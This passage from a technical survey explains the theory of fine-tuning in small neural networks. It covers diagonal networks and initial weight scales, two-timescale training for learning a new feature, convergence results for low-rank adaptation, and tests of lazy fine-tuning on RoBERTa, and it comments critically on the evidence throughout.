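The tone example shows how these penalties affect the fine-tuned model. Suppose pretraining taught a diagonal reward model correctness at strength 1 and nothing about tone. The fine-tuning data again contain only confident correct answers and hesitant wrong ones, so any coefficients with $c_1+3c_2=1$ fit the data. The table gives the penalty for a unit weight on each kind of feature and the score the fine-tuned model assigns to a confident wrong answer. Penalties are comparable only within a row.

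| Absolute scale | Relative scale | Cost on a learned feature | Cost on an unlearned feature | Score of a confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.48 | −0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.23 | 1.81 | −0.52 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | 2.15 | 4.11 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

All four networks computed the same function before fine-tuning and were then fine-tuned on the same data. Two still penalise the confident wrong answer, while the other two reward it. A developer could not have predicted which would happen from any test of the pretrained model's outputs, because the networks' weights differed in ways that didn't affect those outputs.

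In the bottom row, the network has almost no bias toward learned over unlearned features. With a relative scale of $-0.99$, it is still biased toward the learned feature by a factor of 1.9, but it also has a strong bias toward using few features. Splitting a unit weight equally between two learned features reduces the penalty by 48 per cent at $\lambda=0$ but only 16 per cent at $\lambda=-0.99$. The bias toward few features puts most of the weight on tone, as in rich training from scratch.

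### Where the effect of relative scale comes from

Anguita and colleagues attribute the effect of a negative relative scale to the first layer staying comparatively small even after pretraining. When the absolute scale is small, however, their equations give first-layer weights that are not small but nearly cancel when added. In the third row of the table, the first-layer weights of the learned feature end pretraining at $w_+=0.75$ and $w_-=-0.65$. The step that rebalances the pathways adds them, leaving 0.10. With $\lambda=0.99$, the weights are almost the same size but have the same sign, so the sum is 1.42.

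A network with only one pathway has no second pathway to cancel the first. The conserved difference $w^2-v^2$ is at most 0.01 here, so a feature learned at strength 1 ends with $w$ close to 1 whatever the relative scale. Imbalance would matter only if the starting weights were large, as in the earlier network that began at $v=10$ and ended with $w=0.1$. The theorem is correct for the procedure it describes, but a small imbalance in an ordinary network may not have the same effect.

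Scaling the weights down after pretraining, as Lippl and Lindsey did, does not depend on this cancellation. If the readout restarts at zero, $s_i$ is proportional to the square of the first-layer weights, so multiplying those weights by 0.1 in the second row of the table gives exactly the third row.

### A trade-off between reuse and sparsity

Under the penalty, fine-tuning can't both reuse pretrained features as strongly as possible and rely on as few of them as possible. Lippl and Lindsey measure the preference for few features by the $\ell$-order, the percentage increase in the penalty when the new weight $c_i$ grows by 1 per cent. It is 1 for a sum of absolute values, which favours few features, and 2 for a sum of squares, which doesn't. They measure reuse by the percentage change in the penalty when the pretrained strength grows by 1 per cent. This is 0 if pretraining is irrelevant and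 $-1$ if the penalty is inversely proportional to the strength.

For vanishingly small starting weights and a zero readout, the two measures add up to exactly 1, because $s_i$ is then proportional to the pretrained strength. Doubling both the strength and the new weight therefore leaves $c_i/s_i$ unchanged and doubles the penalty. Strong reuse, at $-1$, thus requires an $\ell$-order of 2. Anguita and colleagues proved that the sum lies between 1 and 2 for arbitrary starting weights, so other starting weights can worsen the compromise but not improve it. For the learned feature in the table, the two measures are 1.89 and $-0.88$ at relative scale 0, and 1.23 and $-0.23$ at relative scale $-0.99$.

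This gives four regimes of fine-tuning, which extend the distinction between lazy and rich training. Anguita and colleagues compared them on new tasks that use none, all, or only some of the pretrained features.

| Regime | Starting weights that lead to it | Penalty | Task for which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, ignores pretraining | Relative scale near −1, zero readout | Sum of $\lvert c_i\rvert$ | No shared features |
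| Lazy, uses pretraining | Small absolute scale, relative scale near 1 | Sum of $c_i^2/\lvert c_i^{\rm pre}\rvert$ | All features shared |
| Lazy, ignores pretraining | Large absolute scale or large readout | Sum of $c_i^2$ | None of the three |
| Rich, uses pretraining | Small absolute scale, intermediate relative scale | Between the first two | A subset of the pretrained features |

### Calculating the error after fine-tuning

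The penalty determines which solution training reaches, but not how far that solution is from the ground truth, which Anguita and colleagues calculate with the replica method. They draw Gaussian inputs, make the pretraining target depend on a random tenth of them, and choose separately how many of those inputs and how many of the others the fine-tuning target depends on. They then let the number of inputs grow while keeping the number of fine-tuning examples per input fixed at $\alpha$.

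In this limit each coefficient can be treated as a separate problem. Training behaves as if it observed the true coefficient plus Gaussian noise, then shrank the result according to the penalty. If the labels have no noise, the variance of this effective noise is

$$\theta_0=\frac{p}{\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the mean squared error of all the coefficients. Errors in the other coefficients disturb each measurement, and more data average the disturbance out. With one example for every four inputs and a mean squared error of 0.1, each coefficient has an effective noise variance of 0.4. The unknown $p$ determines the noise, and the noise determines $p$, so Anguita and colleagues solve numerically for values that agree. A second equation of the same kind sets the strength of the shrinkage.

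The step that separates the coefficients has no general proof, though rigorous work has since confirmed similar predictions for simpler penalties. Anguita and colleagues trained diagonal networks with 5,000 inputs and 14 random seeds, and the results followed the predicted curves.

The calculation also covers imperfect pretraining. When pretraining has too few examples to recover the true coefficients, a negative relative scale can help even if the new task uses exactly the same features, because fine-tuning can then correct pretraining errors more easily. If pretraining is very weak, relative scale hardly matters, since there is little to reuse.

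### Tests on deeper networks

Lippl and Lindsey tested their scaling method on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, and fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. Shrinking the weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy, but for a vision transformer, scaling the weights up or down reduced accuracy.

To test whether nested feature selection explained this, they measured how many dimensions a network's internal representation effectively occupies. Selection should reduce that number while keeping nearly all the remaining dimensions within the pretrained ones. The transformer followed this pattern without scaling, but the ResNet did so only after they shrank its weights. These results fit their account, although they admit that a theory of shallow networks can't explain why the two architectures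 need different scales.

Anguita and colleagues repeated the image test with a version of each of their three parameters. To imitate a negative relative scale, they multiplied the starting weights of the embedding layer and the first three of the four residual stages by a factor below 1 before pretraining. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though the gain did not rise or fall consistently with the factor. Larger weights throughout the network reduced accuracy. A smaller readout at the start of fine-tuning improved accuracy for intermediate numbers of examples. All three changes reduced the dimensions of the final layer as predicted.

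Smaller early layers still helped when the optimiser was changed to Adam, the classes were split 60 to 40, or the network was fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers. The reporting is a little untidy, as the main text mentions 50 random class splits and the appendix mentions 30 random seeds.

They also trained a transformer with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. They pretrained it for a million steps on addition and multiplication with the moduli 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned it for 32,000 steps on nine moduli: the three old ones, three new ones built from the same prime factors, such as $55=5\times11$, and three with only new prime factors. Across 25 seeds, smaller starting weights in the embedding layer generally gave a lower error. The moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder, which is expected if the network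 reuses features tied to particular primes.

These tests show that the starting weights chosen before pretraining can affect fine-tuning in deep networks, but they are weaker evidence for the theory's explanation. In the small network, relative scale has its effect because paired pathways cancel when added together. A ResNet has no such pairs, so this cancellation can't occur. It also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and largely removes the effect of the size of the weights before it. Shrinking those weights may therefore affect fine-tuning mainly by changing how large each training step is relative to them. Anguita and colleagues suggest that the optimiser's dynamics may explain the inconsistent ordering.

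The theory's most distinctive prediction is that shrinking the early layers' weights should help when the new task needs a few of the pretrained features and hurt when it needs all of them. Anguita and colleagues did not control how many features the image tasks shared, and smaller early-layer weights generally helped in every setting they tried. A convincing test would use tasks with known overlap to find the point at which shrinking the weights starts to hurt.

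## Analysing fine-tuning that has to learn a new feature

Sometimes a new task depends on a feature that the network didn't learn in pretraining. Linear probing can't solve such a task, and full fine-tuning can create the missing feature but may damage the others. Boursier and Flammarion analyse a training method that avoids both problems in a two-layer ReLU network. Developers of large models more often use low-rank adaptation, which has a separate theory.

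### One missing feature

The teacher in Boursier and Flammarion's model is a sum of ReLU neurons,

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\max(0,\;w_i^*\cdot x),$$

with Gaussian inputs and no noise in the labels. The student also has $m+1$ neurons. Pretraining has given it the first $m$ features exactly, and its last neuron is a spare, with a small length $\alpha$ and a random direction. This is an idealised picture of a network with more neurons than its pretraining task needed. Training tends to shrink neurons that do nothing useful, especially with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

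In two-timescale training, the features follow gradient flow while the readout learns infinitely faster, so the readout is always optimal for the current features. Developers already use a milder version, with lower learning rates for early layers than for later ones.

### Why only the spare neuron turns

Let $\hat w$ be a neuron's direction, scaled to length 1. A ReLU neuron's contribution to the output is

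$$a\,\max(0,\,w\cdot x)=\big(a\|w\|\big)\,\max(0,\,\hat w\cdot x),$$

so lengthening the neuron has the same effect as raising its readout. The readout is already at its best value, which means that a small change in length can't reduce the loss. The gradient therefore has no component along the neuron, and the neuron can only turn.

A neuron's length affects how fast it turns in two ways. The best value of $a\|w\|$ doesn't depend on the length, so a shorter neuron needs a larger readout $a$, and the gradient for $w$ is proportional to $a$. A movement of a given size also turns a shorter neuron through a larger angle. Each effect contributes a factor of $1/\|w\|$, so the turning speed scales as $1/\|w\|^2$. Other things being equal, a neuron of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1. Boursier and Flammarion prove that as $\alpha$ goes to zero, with time measured in units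 of $\alpha^2$, only the spare neuron moves.

Full fine-tuning doesn't separate the neurons in this way. With equal learning rates, a neuron's turning speed is proportional to the ratio of its readout to its length, $a/\|w\|$, and a spare neuron is small in both. In the paper's main experiment, the known neurons start with readouts of about 1 and lengths of about 22, while the spare one starts with a readout of about 0.001 and a length of about 0.022. The ratio is about 0.045 in both cases, so the known features start turning about as readily as the spare.

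### How the spare neuron finds the feature

For the proofs, Boursier and Flammarion assume that the teacher's features have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The average product of two ReLU neurons of length 1 with overlap $q$ is

$$\kappa(q)=\frac{\sqrt{1-q^2}+(\pi-\arccos q)\,q}{2\pi}.$$

This is 0.5 for identical neurons and 0.16, rather than zero, for perpendicular ones, because ReLU outputs are never negative. The known neurons can therefore partly reproduce the missing one's output. If the spare neuron starts perpendicular to all the others, the best readout weights are $1+1/(m+\pi)$ for each known neuron and $1/(m+\pi)$ for the spare.

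The table tracks the spare neuron for $m=20$ with unlimited data, assuming the neuron stays perpendicular to the known features. Here $q$ is the neuron's overlap with the missing feature.

| Overlap $q$ | Time, in units of $\alpha^2$ | Effective readout of the spare neuron | Readout of each known neuron | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.043 | 0.356 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.12 | 1.040 | 0.352 |
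| 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.45 | 1.025 | 0.284 |
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.87 | 1.006 | 0.085 |

The first row is also roughly the best that linear probing can do. The missing neuron's output has a mean square of 0.5, so adjusting the readout removes less than a third of it.

In general, the spare neuron also drifts towards the known features. The proof shows that its overlap with the missing feature grows at a rate of at least a constant times $(1-q)$, while its component along the known features grows at a rate at most proportional to $1/\sqrt m$ plus the component's current size. Both rates are multiplied by the neuron's readout, which affects how fast both movements happen but not which one dominates. When $m$ is large, the neuron reaches the missing feature before it has drifted far towards the known ones.

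Theorem 1 covers training with unlimited data. If $m$ exceeds some constant and $d\ge Cm^2\ln(1/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the starting direction,

$$q(t)\ge1-e^{-c\,(t-Cm)}\qquad\text{for all }t\ge Cm.$$

Here $c$ and $C$ are unspecified positive constants. Theorem 2 gives the same guarantee for $n$ training examples, provided that

$$n\ge C\,\big(d+\ln(1/\delta)\big).$$

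Boursier and Flammarion attribute the delay $Cm$ to the spare neuron's readout, which starts at around $1/m$ and slows the first movements. But the readout grows as the neuron turns. In the simplified calculation behind the table, increasing the number of known features from 20 to 200 raises the time to reach $q=0.5$ only from about 6 to about 11. The actual delay may therefore be much shorter than the one in the theorem.

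### Why the input needs so many dimensions

With unlimited data, the loss is a constant minus $H^2/D$. $D$ is positive and measures how much of the spare neuron's output the known neurons can't reproduce. $H$ measures how well that part matches the missing feature, and the neuron's best readout is $H/D$. Training never reduces $H^2/D$, so $H$ can't pass through zero. If the readout starts negative, it stays negative and the neuron never reaches the missing feature. It moves instead toward a spurious local minimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists.

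Near the start, for large $m$,

$$H\approx\frac{0.34}{m}+\frac q4,$$

and $q$ is a random number of typical size $1/\sqrt d$. The positive first term reliably outweighs the random second one only if $\sqrt d$ is well above $m$, which explains the condition on $d$.

With $m=20$ known features and $d=500$ inputs, the readout starts negative in roughly 9 per cent of random starts. This falls to about 0.4 per cent with 2,000 inputs and rises to about 24 per cent with 500 inputs and 40 known features. Besides a positive readout, the proof requires the spare neuron to start almost perpendicular to the known features. For $m=20$, a typical random start needs about 29,000 inputs to meet that requirement.

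Several spare neurons might remove the problem, since only one of them has to start in the right place. Boursier and Flammarion suggest this but don't prove it, because the neurons would then interact.

### How many examples pretraining saves

Learning all $m+1$ features from scratch takes at least on the order of $md$ examples, while fine-tuning takes on the order of $d$, because fine-tuning has fewer unknowns to determine. With $m=20$ and $d=500$, the teacher has 21 features of 500 numbers each, or 10,500 unknowns, which 4,000 labelled examples can't determine. If 20 features are already known, the student has to find only the 500 numbers of the remaining feature and 21 readouts.

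Pretraining does more here than speed up training. A network that starts from random weights can fit the 4,000 examples, but so can many networks that predict badly on new inputs. For a fixed $d$, the number of examples in Theorem 2 doesn't depend on $m$, although $d$ has to grow with $m^2$.

Pretraining can also reduce the number of labelled examples that fine-tuning needs by revealing the direction the new task depends on. Boursier and Flammarion report that Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen (2025) prove an advantage of this kind for a single-index model. In their setting, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which inputs vary most, can recover the needed direction from the unlabelled pretraining data.

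For example, inputs might have 1,000 dimensions and twice as much variance along the hidden direction as along any other. With 10,000 unlabelled examples, the standard formula for PCA then gives an overlap of about 0.9 between the top principal component and the hidden direction. A neuron initialised along that component avoids the long search that a high information exponent would otherwise cause. In Boursier and Flammarion's model, inputs vary equally in every direction, so the missing feature can only be learned from the labels.

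*On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2023) gives an earlier and more general result, comparing pretraining with learning from $n$ labelled examples alone. Without pretraining, the error bound is of order $\sqrt{\mathcal C/n}$, where $\mathcal C$ measures the combined complexity of the representation and the prediction rule. Pretraining provably helps when unlabelled examples far outnumber labelled ones and the prediction rule alone is less complex than the two together.

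### Five ways to fine-tune the same network

Boursier and Flammarion tested their theory with $m=20$, $d=500$ and $n=4{,}000$. They drew the teacher's features at random, so the features were neither perpendicular nor equally long. They trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and in the two-timescale runs the readout's learning rate was 1,000 times that of the features.

The comparison included L2-SP, which penalises the squared distance between the hidden weights and their pretrained values. Feature distortion was measured by refitting the readout to the pretraining task after fine-tuning and recording the error.

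| Method | Damage to known features | New feature | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Large, from the start | Not reliably learned | High |
| Linear probing | None | Not learned | Stops at a floor |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | Comparable to full fine-tuning | Partly learned, late | Low at first, then rises |
| Two-timescale training | Almost none | Learned | Low, after many more epochs |
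| Penalty on leaving the starting weights | Low | Learned | Low, after many more epochs |

Every method except linear probing reached nearly zero training error, so their errors on new data differ because they found different solutions. A network trained from random weights also fitted the training data, but its error on new data was too large to show on the chart.

Kumar and colleagues recommended probing first to remedy feature distortion, but this relies on probing to leave only small errors. Here probing leaves most of the missing feature unexplained, and training to reduce this error in the second stage also changes the known features. The error on new data was lowest at around epoch 160, when the network still hadn't learned the new feature. By epoch 5,000 the network had partly learned it, but the damage to the other features outweighed the gain.

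Slight distortions of the known features made predictions noticeably worse, even when the features kept an overlap of about 0.997 with their original directions. A distortion of this size in one neuron causes an error of only 0.6 per cent of that neuron's mean square output, but if the errors of 20 neurons are independent, they add up to 12 per cent of one neuron's mean square output.

The penalty works for much the same reason as two-timescale training. Turning the spare neuron all the way round moves it by at most 0.045, which adds 0.002 to the squared distance, whereas turning a known neuron to an overlap of 0.997 adds about 3. The spare neuron then needs a very large readout to have any effect, so it matters that the penalty excludes the readout; penalising all the weights did substantially worse. Boursier and Flammarion tried about a dozen penalty strengths but only three or four learning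 rates for each method, which may make the penalty look slightly better than it is.

They relaxed two more assumptions in further runs. A student with 80 spare neurons instead of one behaved much the same. They then replaced the idealised starting point with a 100-neuron network pretrained for a million steps on a task with 20 features. The fine-tuning task used ten of those features and a new one. Two-timescale training again learned the new feature with little distortion and seemed to do slightly better than the penalty, but it needed more epochs and 8,000 examples.

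The last experiment supports the claim about preserving features better than the claim about saving data. Its teacher has 5,500 unknowns (11 features of 500 numbers each), so 8,000 examples could in principle determine all of them without pretraining. Boursier and Flammarion don't report a run from random weights for this task.

### Low-rank adaptation when the change is small

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, protects pretrained weights by freezing them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, it trains only an added matrix that is the product of two thin ones:

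$$W_0+BA.$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is called the rank. $B$ starts at zero, so the network's outputs are unchanged at first. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 update has only 65,536 trainable numbers and a rank-1 update has 8,192. The task in Boursier and Flammarion's model needs only a rank-1 update, because the starting weights differ from the teacher's in a single row.

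Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, analysed LoRA in the lazy regime, where the network's output is approximately linear in the change $BA$. The problem is still not convex, because $B$ and $A$ multiply each other, so training could in principle stop at a bad local minimum. They proved that it doesn't, after a slight perturbation of the loss, if

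$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2}>KN,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ the number of outputs. Gradient descent that converges from a random start then converges to the best solution.

The condition comes from comparing the $KN$ linear constraints that the data impose on the change with the $r(r+1)/2$ directions in which a rank-$r$ change can be adjusted. When there are more directions than constraints, some adjustment leaves every prediction the same and can be used to lower the rank. Jang and colleagues use this to prove that a best solution with $r(r+1)/2\le KN$ always exists.

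Rank can also be too low to fit the examples. Suppose the change is a 2-by-2 matrix with rows $(p,q)$ and $(s,t)$, and three examples require $p=1$, $t=4$ and $q+s=0$. A rank-1 matrix must satisfy $pt=qs$, which here means $4=-q^2$. No real $q$ satisfies this, so the fit needs rank 2. If the examples don't fix $p$, rank 1 is enough, for example with $p=-1$, $q=2$ and $s=-2$.

With two outputs, the condition requires a rank of 11 for 32 examples and 63 for 1,000. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, so with 32,000 tokens, even 100 single-token examples would require a rank of 2,530, far above what developers use. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so training at a lower rank may still succeed, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

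The lazy approximation also limits the result to small changes. Jang and colleagues rely on earlier experiments that found lazy behaviour in many, but not all, language tasks when the fine-tuning task is phrased as a prompt. Those experiments mostly used small training sets.

### Low-rank adaptation when the change is large

Dayi and Chen (2024), in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*, allow a change comparable in size to the base weights. Their base model is a two-layer network with $k$ features $w_i$ of length 1, the rows of $W$. The teacher has the weights

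$$W^*=W+\xi\,c\,u^{\top}.$$

The change moves every feature along the same new direction $u$. The vector $c$ has random entries $\pm1/\sqrt k$, which set the sign of each movement, and $\xi$ sets the overall size. With $k=100$ perpendicular features and $\xi=5$, the change is half the size of the base matrix and tilts each feature by about 27 degrees. For a change this large, a linear approximation around the base model is too inaccurate to explain successful training.

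The student is given $W$ and $\xi$ and trains only its estimate $\hat u$ of the direction $u$. It replaces $c$ with frozen random signs $\hat c$, about half of which are wrong. Online SGD still recovers $u$, without the long plateau that a high information exponent causes in training from scratch.

The pretrained features remove the plateau because they give the student a large overlap with the teacher before it knows anything about $u$. Let $q$ now be the overlap between $\hat u$ and $u$, and let $\tau=\xi^2/k$. The student's version of a feature then has an overlap with the teacher's version of

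$$\frac{1\pm\tau q}{1+\tau},$$

with a plus if the frozen sign is right and a minus if it is wrong. Take the activation $\mathrm{He}_4$, for which the correlation between the two outputs is the fourth power of this overlap. At $\tau=0.25$ its slope at $q=0$ is $\pm0.41$. In training from scratch, the correlation is $q^4$, with a slope of only about 0.0001 at $q=0.03$.

Neurons with right and wrong signs push in opposite directions, but random signs rarely balance exactly. Among 100 neurons, one sign typically outnumbers the other by about ten, which leaves a clear net push. If the initial overlap has the wrong sign for this push, the theorem doesn't apply, but training can restart from $-\hat u$.

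For perpendicular features and a change with $\xi$ proportional to $\sqrt k$, Dayi and Chen prove that $q^2$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$ within a number of steps of order

$$\frac{d\,k^4}{\varepsilon^4},$$

apart from logarithms. A non-zero first Hermite coefficient in the activation, as ReLU has, reduces this by a factor of $k$. They also allow correlated features, as long as no two are nearly parallel, but then prove the result only for smaller changes with $\xi=1$.

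The bound scales well with $d$ but poorly with everything else. With 1,000 inputs, 10 neurons and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it requires $10^{11}$ examples, more than the $10^9$ given earlier for learning the single hidden direction of $6u^2-u^4$ from scratch. The change also has to be somewhat smaller than the base matrix for the guarantee to be useful. When the two are equal in size, at $\xi=\sqrt k$, one term in the theorem's failure probability is already about 48 per cent.

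A separate theorem compares fine-tuning with training from scratch on the same teacher. Dayi and Chen construct base features whose correlations are exactly cancelled by the added change, so the teacher's features are perpendicular. With a Hermite activation of degree $p>2$, fine-tuning needs a number of examples proportional to the input dimension $d$ for fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Algorithms that learn from scratch using averages of the label times a function of the input need on the order of $d^{p/2}$ such averages, or extremely precise ones. For $p=6$ and $d=1{,}000$, that is about a billion averages. The lower bound doesn't cover methods that first transform the labels, and such methods can make some of these problems much easier.

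### Which assumptions the low-rank proof needs

Dayi and Chen assume that the new direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the pretrained features, and they call this assumption crucial. It rules out fine-tuning that moves one feature towards another that the network already has. Without it, different changes can produce the same function. For example, suppose the pretrained features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with a squared activation and a readout of 1 for both. Moving them by $-1$ and $2$ respectively along $u=(1,0)$ gives the function $(2x_1+x_2)^2$, and so does moving them by $1$ and $-2$ along $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Either change would serve a developer equally well, but a proof that tracks the overlap with one correct direction no longer works.

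In simulations of ReLU networks with 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons, they gave $u$ a component along the pretrained features. The overlap grew in a similar way for every component size they tried. This suggests that the assumption matters more to the proof than to training, at least when there are many more inputs than neurons.

Freezing $\hat c$ also seems harmless. With 2,000 inputs, 50 neurons and movements of unequal size, training $\hat c$ together with $\hat u$ was about twice as fast as freezing it, but the curves had the same shape. For larger changes, $\hat u$ began to align with $u$ while $\hat c$ was still far from $c$, so the early part of joint training resembles training with $\hat c$ frozen. In the theory, recovering $c$ is also easy once $\hat u$ is accurate, because the student can include two versions of each feature, one moved in each direction along $\hat u$, and fit a readout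 to choose between them.

The linearised network failed to reach a low error on these larger changes, which confirms that the lazy analysis doesn't cover them. Changing the activation made little difference, as predicted, and even $\mathrm{He}_3$ produced no initial plateau. The plateau came back when Dayi and Chen made $\xi$ much larger, because the pretrained features then contribute almost nothing to the overlap between student and teacher. They expect this to happen when each feature moves by about $d^{1/4}$ times its length, which is about 5.6 times when $d = 1{,}000$.

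Later work tries to explain LoRA in more general networks. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails Loudly*, argue that training either finds the best low-rank solution or fails in a way that is easy to notice. Their proof uses restricted smoothness, a limit on how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change in low-rank directions.

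Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *LoRA-One*, argue that a single step of the full gradient could be enough for fine-tuning. A calculation by Dayi and Chen shows how this is possible in a small ReLU network. If $\lambda_i$ is the readout of neuron $i$ and $\xi=1$, the average of the input times the gap between the teacher's output and the base model's output is

$$\frac12\Big(\sum_i\lambda_ic_i\Big)\,u.$$

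One average over the data is therefore enough to find $u$, unless the movements cancel. For example, if the readouts are equal and exactly half of the features move each way, the sum is zero and the average gives no information about $u$. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on Llama 2-7B, but took the results for ordinary rank-8 LoRA from an earlier paper because they had limited computing resources.

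## Testing whether a conclusion holds in a large network

A theorem about a two-layer network provides at most a hypothesis about a language model. To test it, a researcher first identifies the assumption the proof depends on and runs a simulation that violates it, which takes very little time or compute. If the conclusion still holds, the researcher restates it as a prediction about something measurable in any network, such as a score or an accuracy, and tests it in a mid-sized network and then in a large one. Finally, the researcher checks whether a rival explanation predicts the same result.

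### What can carry over

The tone example assumed gradient flow, but developers usually train language models with Adam. Early in training, Adam with a small learning rate behaves much like sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) used this approximation to extend lazy-training theory to Adam. In the tone example, gradient flow from zero stopped at $(0.1,\,0.3)$, but sign descent from zero moves the weights along $(1,1)$ and stops at $(0.25,\,0.25)$.

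| Size of the tone attribute | Score of a confident wrong answer, gradient flow | The same score, sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ±6 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The theorem doesn't carry over to sign descent. Gradient flow from zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is 0.10 in the first row, while sign descent reaches one with a sum of 0.125. The mechanism is the same because tone and correctness always occur together in the training data, and both methods put some weight on tone. A more emphatic tone raises the score under either method, though by a different amount.

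In a language model, researchers can seldom test more than the direction of a predicted effect. Checking a rate such as $d^3$ requires knowing $d$, the number of independent inputs, and nobody knows that number for a piece of text. But getting the direction right is weak evidence for a theory, because several mechanisms can produce the same direction. Shrinking a ResNet's early layers improved fine-tuning, as Anguita and colleagues predicted, although a ResNet has none of the paired pathways that produce the effect in their theory. To test a mechanism, researchers have to measure an intermediate effect that it requires, such as how far the features moved.

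### Whether fine-tuning is lazy

Jang and colleagues' guarantee for low-rank adaptation holds only if fine-tuning is lazy, meaning that the tangent kernel stays nearly constant. The two-weight network shows when to expect lazy fine-tuning. Suppose the network has a slope of 1 after pretraining, with $v=w=1$, and the fine-tuning target has a different slope.

| New slope | Kernel factor, start to end | Time to get halfway | The same time in the linearised model |
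|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 to 2.2 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2 to 8 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| −1 | 2 to 0 | never | 0.35 |

For a positive slope, the kernel changes by the same percentage as the function, so fine-tuning is nearly lazy if the pretrained network is already nearly right. In the last row, the two weights shrink to zero together and get stuck, which a slight difference between them would prevent. Varying the scale $\xi$ in Dayi and Chen's model gives a similar experiment in a larger network. Training becomes lazy as $\xi$ approaches zero, and the problem approaches learning a single hidden direction from scratch as $\xi$ grows.

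Malladi and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide networks, including transformers. They call a task natural if the pretrained network's error signal on it, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, vanishes as the network widens. Fine-tuning on a natural task becomes lazy in the limit of infinite width, provided the output stays finite and can still change. A task that needs a new random readout can't be natural, because even a very good pretrained network starts with a large error on it. If researchers instead phrase the task as filling in a missing word, the network can use what it learned in pretraining. The theory therefore predicts that fine-tuning will look lazy with a suitable prompt but not without one.

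The test compared ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression, which keeps the pretrained model's gradients as fixed features. It used RoBERTa-base, a language model of about 125 million weights that was trained to fill in missing words. The test covered 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per label and five random training sets for each task. To classify the sentiment of a review, for example, the researchers added "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

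Malladi and colleagues set three conditions for lazy behaviour: kernel regression had to reach at least 90 per cent of the accuracy of fine-tuning, the linearised model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries had to change by less than 2.0 on average. The table gives accuracies for some of the tasks, with 64 examples per label and stochastic gradient descent.

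| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Polarity of an opinion (MPQA) | 84.8% | 81.2% |
| Question and answer sentence (QNLI) | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| The same, other sentences (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

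By their count, kernel regression solved 12 of the 14 tasks, although the average accuracies put three tasks below the 90 per cent mark, not two. Eight of the 12 consistently showed lazy behaviour. The prediction about prompts held up well. On tasks where kernel regression came within 3 points of fine-tuning when a prompt was used, it fell as much as 16 points behind without one.

The conditions are lenient. A linearised model can pass while missing half the improvement. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand, and they describe the change in the kernel as a relative distance, so an entry could almost triple and still count as fixed. The eight successes therefore show that the kernel is a useful approximation for those tasks, not that the infinite-width limit describes them accurately.

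Five tasks (TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA) consistently did not show lazy behaviour, which Malladi and colleagues attribute to their prompts. The TREC prompt was only a blank and a colon in front of the question. For MNLI and SNLI, the model had to put "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" between two sentences, and "Maybe" made the result ungrammatical. The first sentence in QNLI is often a question that has no yes-or-no answer. MPQA examples are often just one or two words, and "It was great" reads oddly after them.

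These explanations are plausible but were proposed after the failures. The simplest version of the theory also makes the wrong prediction for tasks that compare sentences. In the two-weight network, a good start makes training lazy, but these tasks showed the reverse pattern. Kernel regression did poorly on MNLI and SNLI, where the pretrained model was already much better than chance, and nearly as well as fine-tuning on QNLI and RTE, where the pretrained model was close to chance. On AG News, kernel regression worked but fine-tuning with Adam wasn't lazy, apparently because the best learning rate in the search was large.

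Lazy-regime theorems have some support for prompted classification with little data. Dayi and Chen point out that results improve a great deal with more than a few dozen examples, where the kernel picture is less relevant. The supporting evidence also comes from RoBERTa-base, which is very small by current standards.

Malladi and colleagues also used the kernel to explain why low-rank adaptation works. Low-rank adaptation starts with one of its two matrices random and the other at zero, so its first gradient is a random projection of the full gradient. The kernel is made of inner products between gradients, which random projections roughly preserve, so it barely changes if the rank $r$ is high enough. In a single layer, the typical error in an inner product is about $1/\sqrt r$ of the product of the two gradients' lengths, which is 35 per cent at rank 8 and 13 per cent at rank 64. This explanation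 applies only where full fine-tuning is lazy.

### When the features move in both stages

If fine-tuning isn't lazy, a theory has to describe how features change during both pretraining and fine-tuning. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) does this for infinitely wide networks under mean-field scaling, with a separate richness parameter for each stage.

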